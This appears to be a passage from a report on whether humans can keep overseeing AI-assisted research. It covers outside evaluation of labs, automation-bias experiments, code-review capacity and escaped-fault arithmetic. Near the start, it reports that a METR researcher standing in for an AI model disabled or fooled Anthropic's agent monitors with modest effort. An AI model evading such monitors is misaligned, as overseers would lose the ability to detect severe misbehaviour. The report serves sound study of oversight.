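Under all these rules, the people who approve a decision work for the company that wants to go ahead. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their internal work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's investor prospectus, notes that Anthropic would accept these evaluators even if other companies did not, but would adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

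METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Someone without such access, reading only a published description of the monitors, could not have discovered their weakness or why it mattered less than it seemed.

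Other companies have allowed more limited access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from misaligned AI agents the companies used internally.

Anthropic's policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they normally receive everything the company can legally share. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they can criticise its reasoning as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

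But the reviewers can't block Anthropic's plans, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The current policy would not require Anthropic to change its plans after such a verdict.

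Outside evaluation is therefore a form of reporting. It is probably the best form available, because evaluators can check a company's claims and embarrass it if the evidence is poor. Public embarrassment may change a company's mind when a delay would do it little harm, but it is much less likely to work when the company thinks a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Does anyone have to understand the work?

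Bodkin and colleagues looked for a rule that would make continued development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building. They found no published system of safety checks for frontier AI that included one. (They propose such a rule themselves, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but they also describe the nearest alternatives in enough detail for readers to check.)

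The frameworks and laws described above support that finding. Anthropic's policy requires approval from two officers and shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, but none of these people has to show that they understand how the company built its latest model. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risk, which one well-informed team could do even if most engineers had lost track of their agents' work. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding, but only for people who oversee high-risk systems in use.

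Audits of AI companies have the same limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for this standard check that a company has suitable management processes, not whether its staff understand the results. The most demanding proposal Bodkin and colleagues found would let outside auditors spend months at a company and interview its staff, but the interviews would cover how the company's processes work in practice.

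Some other industries do test people's understanding. US nuclear plant operators, for example, must pass an examination before they can run a reactor. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a reactor follows well-understood principles, while nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. That is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation of the model, but an engineer should still know why a data filter reads to the end of each document, because people designed the filter and its purpose is clear.

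They also argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless", which is a slight overstatement. Even an uninformed approval takes time, creates a record and gives someone a chance to ask a question, though it does little to catch mistakes like the one in the filter.

Anthropic may adopt a rule that addresses this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's prospectus, Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight and an adequate understanding of the process, even if this becomes technically possible. The company told investors that it was considering an amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep frontier development under human control. The amendment could make the Beijing statement's principle company policy, and might add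 a requirement to understand the process, which the statement lacks. A month later, the July version of the policy was still in force.

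## How well do people catch AI mistakes?

People often miss a machine's mistakes even when they can see the evidence. They catch more when they are better at the task than the machine, and probably also when they find out afterwards whether they were right. An engineer who approves an AI agent's code may not have either advantage.

In the coding experiment described earlier, fewer than one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Psychologists documented similar behaviour in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and called it automation bias. They distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

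Either error could let through the faulty data filter. If the engineer merges the change because the agent describes it as a safe speed-up, she makes a commission error. If she doesn't read the change because an automated reviewer didn't flag it, she makes an omission error. The omission is harder to notice afterwards because she never made a decision about the change.

### The cockpit experiments

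*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid sometimes wasn't.

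Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

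On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They already knew it could be wrong, so warning people that a machine makes mistakes probably isn't enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. Skitka's figures imply that students with the aid got about 11 more events right than the others on the 88 where it worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had trusted the aid just as much however often it failed, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

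In a second experiment, Skitka's team had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Displaying the word "verify" with each instruction didn't reduce errors either. Warning students about both types of error beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

This is discouraging for rules that rely on a second checker, such as the EU's requirement that two people verify a biometric match. But Skitka's pairs shared one screen, and the second student also had to do 75 multiplication problems. Two people who check separately, with nothing else to do, might catch more mistakes.

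Experienced pilots also made these errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

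### Does accountability help?

Holding people responsible for the result may make them check more carefully. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify it, and they made fewer errors.

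But people can be held accountable without feeling accountable. In their study of pilots flying with modern computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were, and this had no significant effect on performance. Only the pilots who said they felt responsible did better. This could be because feeling responsible makes people careful, or because careful people tend to feel responsible. If it's the second, putting an engineer's name on every merge will produce very little extra checking.

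The pilots' accounts weren't reliable either. When they explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected but that weren't there. An engineer who says she checked the filter change may sincerely believe it even if she didn't. To find out how well its reviewers check, a company should test them instead of asking them.

### People and AI deciding together

In most recent experiments, a person sees an AI system's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this and related kinds, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

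The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to compare tasks with different scoring. People and AI together outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large improvement. But they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, an organisation would have done better to use only the better of the two.

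The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
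|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The paper's hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give a score of 88 per cent on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The bird identifiers achieved most of the possible improvement. The people checking hotel reviews had slightly more to gain from combining the two judgements, but they overruled the AI in the wrong places and scored lower than the AI alone.

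This is a serious problem for human oversight of AI research, because as models overtake engineers at more tasks, more reviews will resemble the hotel task than the bird task. However, the experiments predate today's models, and about 85 per cent of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, which are very different from reading a code change. In tasks that involved creating something, humans and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

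### Experts and code

Expertise may not help people catch AI mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants. DHInsights reports a more direct test of doctors, led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, using an AI system that classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate whether or not they received the treatment. The doctors saw these outcomes but didn't realise that the treatment was useless. They seemed no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study.

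That is worrying, though anyone would find it hard to judge from a series of cases whether a treatment is effective. A doctor reviewing a single diagnosis can use much more of her knowledge.

Running tests is a tempting shortcut for programmers who are checking code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. The filter change could pass every such test if the sample documents were all one page long.

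People may also question AI less when its output looks finished. *Anthropic Study Reveals Users Skip Critical Checks on AI-Generated Code* (Dicki, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from January 2026. When Claude produced something like code or a document, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. These differences are small and may exaggerate the problem, since users can run the code or read the document without mentioning it in the conversation.

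### Why better AI makes checking harder

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI system, 10 of which are faulty. She catches 6 of the faulty ones (60 per cent) and misses 4. She also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound ones (5 per cent), so only about one in nine of her flags is right.

In general, if *b* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* the share of faults she catches and *w* the share of sound outputs she wrongly flags, then

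share of flags that are right = *cb* / (*cb* + *w*(1 − *b*))

The table shows what happens if the AI gets better while the engineer stays exactly as good as she was:

| Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 1% | 0.4 |

Most of her objections are justified in the first row, but in the last row she has to raise about 84 to find one real fault. Each false alarm takes up her time and probably leads to an argument with a colleague who wants to merge the change. Most people in her position would start flagging less and skimming more, nearly always without consequences.

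The last row is still the safest of the three because the fewest faults get through. But it is dangerous to assume that the reviewer will still catch 60 per cent of them. Her catch rate will fall if she pays less attention, or if the AI stops making obvious mistakes before it stops making subtle ones.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave operators to supervise the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But operators learned to handle unusual situations by doing the routine work that the machine now does. As the automation improves, they intervene less often but in harder cases, and they have had less practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

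Bainbridge predicts both that people will lose skills they already have and that newcomers will never acquire them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates these two cases and notes that both can apply to the same person, since a veteran programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar library.

Some evidence for the first prediction comes from aviation. Inside Science describes a study in which Casner's team put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied the level of automation and introduced failures. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but thinking skills, such as keeping track of the plane's position, faded in those who relied on the automation. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, people who rely on automation could also get worse at code review, which is almost entirely a thinking skill.

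### Learning to code with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second prediction in a randomised experiment with 52 developers. The developers all used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

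The developers who had used AI averaged about 50 per cent, and the others about 65 per cent. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and one this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

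The largest gap was on debugging questions, where people had to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since reviewers of AI-written code have to find errors. The breakdown by question type wasn't part of the study's original plan, so it deserves less confidence than the overall result.

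Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the most motivated learners might have done well anyway.

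The experiment doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that the quiz came straight after the tasks and may not predict how well people will know the subject months later. InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic, Tom Smykowski, who objects that the experiment measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He's right about the scope, but this isn't very reassuring, because people who build AI systems constantly have to learn new tools and code, and they will have to review what agents do with them.

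Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI gained less skill, but this may be because weaker students needed more help. InfoQ mentions another study that concluded that using a language model "might not hinder, and could potentially aid, student performance".

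Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises research by Kreitmeir and Raschky on 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that the quality of less experienced users' code improved when Italians lost access. It is more likely that these users had been accepting bad suggestions, which is automation bias, than that they had lost the ability to program unaided, which should have made their code worse. The ban also came only months after ChatGPT's release, too early for much skill to have faded.

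So Bainbridge's second prediction has decent support in the short term, but the first has much less in programming. A company could have engineers do some work without AI, but it would have to make sure they did. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

### When an imperfect reviewer is worth having

Removing people from every task that AI does better can be a mistake, although Vaccaro and colleagues' results might suggest doing so. If 10 of the engineer's 1,000 outputs are faulty, approving everything is right 99 per cent of the time. The engineer misses 4 faults and raises about 50 false alarms, so she is right only about 95 per cent of the time. She makes the system less accurate, even though she stops 6 of the 10 faults.

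Accuracy is the wrong measure here because it treats a false alarm and a missed fault as equally bad. Leaving aside her reading time, the reviewer is worth having if a missed fault is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm (49.5 divided by 6). A false alarm on the filter change might take an hour to discuss, while missing the fault would put test questions into a whole training run.

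At six minutes each, reading 1,000 outputs takes her 100 hours, or nearly 17 hours for every fault she catches. That's worthwhile if the fault would spoil an expensive training run, but far too long for a typo in a comment. She would also need to have 100 hours available, which becomes less likely as agents produce more work.

People add the most when they know something the machine doesn't. The bird identifiers were already better than the AI. Ryo, the biologist who plotted the fly's legs, could spot an impossible walk in seconds but couldn't do the rest of the analysis any faster than the agent. Someone can be worse than an AI system at a whole task and still be better at one part of it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. The combination did slightly better than either alone in those three, but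 that is too few experiments to prove much.

Experiments may also underestimate people by giving them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only 10 included any experiment in which participants found out whether their answers were right. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session with no practice or feedback, which makes it hard to learn when to trust an AI.

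Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Adding feedback was associated with doing better than that baseline by 0.30, though the true effect could be zero. This may be because an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments may account for the difference.

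If Berger and colleagues are right, accurate feedback could make reviewers much better at catching AI mistakes. But the engineer who approves the filter change would see a faster pipeline and inflated scores, and this misleading feedback would lead her to trust the agent more.

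## Can human review keep up with AI output?

Human review can keep up with AI output only if people spend far more of their day on it, or if agents produce less than they could. The evidence so far mostly suggests that people are reviewing a smaller share of the code and commenting on less of it.

Suppose a team of 50 engineers makes 100 code changes a day, and each takes 30 minutes to review properly. Review then takes 50 hours a day, or one hour per engineer. If the team adopts AI agents and starts making 800 changes a day, reviewing them all would take 400 hours, or eight hours per engineer, which is a full working day.

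If the engineers still have only 50 hours a day, they can review 100 of the 800 changes properly (12.5 per cent) and let the rest through, or spend three minutes and 45 seconds on each change. Either way, the oversight gap is 350 hours a day. In under four minutes, an engineer looking at the faulty filter change would probably see that the new code is faster and not wonder why the old code read to the end of each document.

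The team could also insist on a proper review of every change. It would still merge 100 changes a day, but another 700 would join the queue each day, so it would gain very little from its faster agents.

### Why the pressure to drop review grows

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much a slow step holds back everything else. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes *S* times faster:

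*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project needs 90 hours of writing and testing code and 10 hours of human review. If agents make the first part eight times faster, it takes 11.25 hours, and the whole project takes 21.25 hours instead of 100, which is 4.7 times faster. Review then grows from a tenth of the total time to almost half. Even if the agents finished instantly, the 10 hours of review would remain, so the project could be at most ten times faster.

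Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck there. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

A company gains more by skipping human review as the rest of development gets faster. Suppose a new model takes 14 weeks to develop, including two weeks of review. Without the review it would take 12 weeks, so the company would work 17 per cent faster. If AI agents then cut the other 12 weeks to two, the whole cycle would take four weeks, and dropping the review would double the pace. The review may be just as useful as before, but a manager who wouldn't drop it to work 17 per cent faster might well do so to work twice as fast, especially if a competitor already had.

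Some companies have already dropped human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, instead requires human review of every change.

### How much more code there is

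The eightfold increase in the example comes from Anthropic, which reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose. The 2024 baseline is the clearer comparison.

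Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thinks even that is somewhat high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI was as useful as having staff work about 1.55 times faster. By its estimate, even a true fourfold speed-up would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster, partly because faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

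These caveats matter a lot for the pace of research but much less for review, because reviewers have to read unnecessary code too. If engineers merge eight times as much code but achieve only twice as much with it, reviewers still have eight times as much to read.

A company could review every change an AI makes and still finish far sooner than if people did all the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. At half an hour each, reviewing 800 fixes would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. That is far more than one person can do in a month, but still much less than four years.

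### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens to human review when developers use AI coding tools. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

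It reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied output by at least about 1.5, and possibly accounts for the whole increase.

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

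The percentages understate what happened, because the total was growing. For every 100 changes the company handled at first, it handled about 310 by the end. Applying the shares to those totals gives a rough picture:

| What people did with a change | At first | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
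| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra changes were approved without comment or not reviewed at all. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved silently, since a good change may need no comment. But the median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so there was more in each one to comment on.

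After the target was announced, AI-written changes got about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They also took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging. The problem was the number of AI-written changes, not that reviewers neglected them in particular. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by routing work around human review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

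The researchers detected no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures would miss the faulty filter, for example, because nobody would see a reason to undo it.

### What reviewers report

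One company's records can't show whether this is typical, but developers elsewhere describe similar problems. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Forty-seven per cent said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 per cent said they did so less often. One developer said that colleagues who send changes for review "want an approval, they don't want a review".

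Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those with a grievance may have been more eager to answer. Still, the gap between the two groups is large.

The survey also gives reason to doubt the assumption that each review takes a fixed 30 minutes. Many respondents said that changes were more often too large and that authors were more often unable to explain them. In interviews, developers said they used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely. Now they can't tell how much of it the colleague has looked at, so one of them treats every change as if an intern had written it.

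AI can also help people review. 68 per cent of respondents said it made them faster, while 11 per cent said it made them slower. But the team in the example would have to review eight times faster to get through 800 changes in 50 hours. Developers who used AI for review were no less likely to have trouble keeping up, though this may be because the busiest reviewers are the ones who use it.

### Open-source AI projects

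Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public AI projects. They compared code changes from 224 organisations on GitHub in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. The amount of code the median regular contributor submitted per quarter rose 2.8-fold, a large increase but far smaller than Anthropic's.

Formal review held steady for changes with no detectable AI involvement. Someone other than the author reviewed about 77 per cent of them in early 2024 and 79 per cent in June 2026. Changes with signs of AI use had somewhat lower rates, but the difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more core contributors. These figures count an approval without comment as a review, so the rate could stay near 80 per cent even if reviews thinned in the way He and colleagues found.

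Results were worse for 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20 per cent in June 2026. But among projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44 per cent, not far below where it started, so much of the fall seems to come from a change in which projects were in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may have been running simple scripts instead of AI agents.

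In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on ordinary changes and 1.4 on changes with signs of AI use.

Part of this drop is mechanical. A reviewer who makes one comment on a 300-line change and one on a 600-line change has halved her rate per line without becoming any less attentive to each change. The study's monthly totals make it possible to estimate how much this matters:

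| Ordinary changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 |

Comments per line fell by 54 per cent, but comments per change fell by only 24 per cent. The AI-assisted changes were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also got about 1.1 comments each. Comments per change still fell, though longer changes ought to need more comments. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway.

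It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the decline in comments, because comments also declined on changes with no detected AI involvement. Some of those changes probably did involve AI, since several tools leave no trace in the public record. Automated reviewers may also have dealt with minor problems before a person looked. The study is decent evidence that human comments haven't grown as fast as code in open-source projects. It is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because open-source projects differ from leading AI companies in who contributes, what they build and how much of the code agents write.

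### Staff who no longer read the code

For that, the public mostly has the word of a few employees. Their statements are testimony, and nobody has established how typical they are.

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also quote him as saying that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of model-driven work. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that AI is becoming dangerous, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

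Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the creator of Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and put the company at the third step, where software reviews code automatically and people handle only exceptions. Anthropic itself published a remark from one of his colleagues, who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Official accounts can sound more reassuring. Google, for instance, has said engineers approve its AI-generated code. But an engineer can approve code without reading it, so Google's statement doesn't contradict the testimony from other companies.

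### The output of an automated laboratory

Code changes are only the end product of an agent's work. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much there would be to supervise if a company ran 10,000 AI researchers around the clock. Each would produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, for a total of 10 million a second, or roughly a trillion a day. A thousand human researchers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day on average, roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output.

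If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will reach about a million within four years. For people to keep up at today's ratio, an automated summary would have to condense 10 million words, about a hundred long books, into two pages.

Lermen assumes fast hardware and enough computing power to keep all the agents busy. A bigger problem with the estimate is that nobody needs to read everything, just as nobody reads every note a colleague makes. If only one token in a thousand ended up in code or a report that a person should see, that would still leave a billion tokens a day, about ten times what the 1,000 researchers could read if they did nothing else. But if the agents were also ten times slower, the researchers could just about manage. The estimate is convincing evidence that people couldn't read everything, but much weaker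 evidence that they couldn't read what matters.

### Does automation free people to review?

The main reason for optimism is that engineers who don't write code have more time to check it. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code entirely and move to reviewing it once AI writes it as well as they do.

The 50 engineers in the example spend seven hours a day on work other than review. If agents took over all of it, the engineers would have exactly the 400 hours a day needed to review 800 changes. But they would have no time to decide what to build, and at 900 changes a day they would fall behind again. Few people could review carefully for eight hours a day anyway. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, and 56 per cent of those asked said reviewing drained them more than it used to.

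Changing what people look for is more promising. In the same survey, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. That could help with mistakes like the faulty filter. But a reviewer has to know the system well to notice such mistakes, and people often learn a system by reading changes to it. One developer hesitated to let an agent review code for him because, he said, review was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

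Time freed by AI may also not go to oversight. At OpenAI, several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall as people turned to agents. One team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve its systems in other ways, which was probably sensible but added nothing to review. At the company that doubled its output, the target counted only merged changes, so reviewing a colleague's code did not raise an engineer's own total. He and colleagues recommend that companies with such targets also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly they review them.

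## What happens to errors when the human check is removed?

More errors get through, unless the AI systems doing the work make fewer of them or software catches the ones that people used to catch. The size of the increase depends heavily on how often human reviewers catch errors that automated ones miss.

### Counting the faults that escape

The number of faults that get past review is

escaped faults = outputs × fault rate × miss rate

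Suppose AI agents make 10,000 code changes, 1 per cent of the changes are faulty, and human reviewers miss 40 per cent of the faulty ones. Then 40 of the 100 faulty changes get past review. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers, so nobody can yet replace these assumed numbers with good data.

Now suppose the company adds an automated reviewer. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that automated review of every change would have stopped about one in three of them. People had already missed these bugs. If the reviewer catches a third of the 40 escaped faults, about 27 remain.

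The reviewer may catch more than a third of all faults, because Anthropic tested it on bugs that its engineers had missed, which are probably harder to spot than most. The company did not report how well the reviewer performs on its own. The bugs also came from product code, which may differ from the code that trains models.

If the automated reviewer, working alone, misses 40 per cent of faults, as people do, then each is more likely than average to miss a fault that the other misses. If their mistakes were independent, the software would miss 40 per cent of the 40 faults that people missed, and 16 would escape both. But 27 escape both, so the software must miss about two-thirds of the faults that people miss.

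The table also shows what happens at eight times the output, which is the increase in code per engineer that Anthropic reported:

| Who checks the changes | Faults that escape from 10,000 changes | Faults that escape from 80,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 800 |
| People alone | 40 | 320 |
| Automated reviewer alone (assumed) | 40 | 320 |
| Both, if their mistakes were independent | 16 | 128 |
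| Both, with shared blind spots | 27 | 213 |

Removing human reviewers raises the number of escaped faults by half, from 27 to 40. If output also grows eightfold, to 80,000 changes, 320 faults escape. Most of that increase comes from the volume, since 213 faults would escape even if people somehow reviewed every change.

To keep the number of faulty changes at 27 without human review, the company would need to cut its fault rate from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which seems achievable. At the higher output it would need a rate of 0.083 per cent, or one faulty change in 1,200, a twelvefold improvement. Many of Anthropic's staff thought by mid-2026 that Claude's code was about as good as human code, which would leave the fault rate at 1 per cent, but Anthropic expected it to become better within the year.

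There is also a decent argument for removing the human reviewer. In this example, she catches only 13 faults that the software would have missed. At half an hour each, 10,000 reviews take 5,000 hours, or about 375 hours for each of those faults. Only a very costly fault would justify more than nine weeks of an engineer's time, and the company would have to know beforehand which changes might contain one.

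The most important assumption is the automated reviewer's miss rate. Anthropic's figure implies that the software catches 13 of the 40 faults that people miss, but it doesn't cover the 60 that people catch. Removing the people would leave the total at 27 escaped faults if the software caught all 60 too, and raise it to 87 if it caught none of them. The assumed total of 40 is towards the optimistic end of that range.

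A company could narrow the range by reversing Anthropic's test. It could collect faults that human reviewers caught and count how many the automated reviewer finds on its own. Chan and colleagues propose retrospective checks of how well oversight works, though they expect these to take companies more effort than the other oversight metrics they recommend.

### Why two reviewers miss the same fault

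A person and an automated reviewer usually look at the same evidence. In the filter example, both would see tidy new code, passing tests and a description that promises a faster pipeline. None of these explains why the old filter read to the end of each document. An engineer might remember the reason, and an AI system with access to old design notes might find it, but a second careful reading of the same change would probably not help either.

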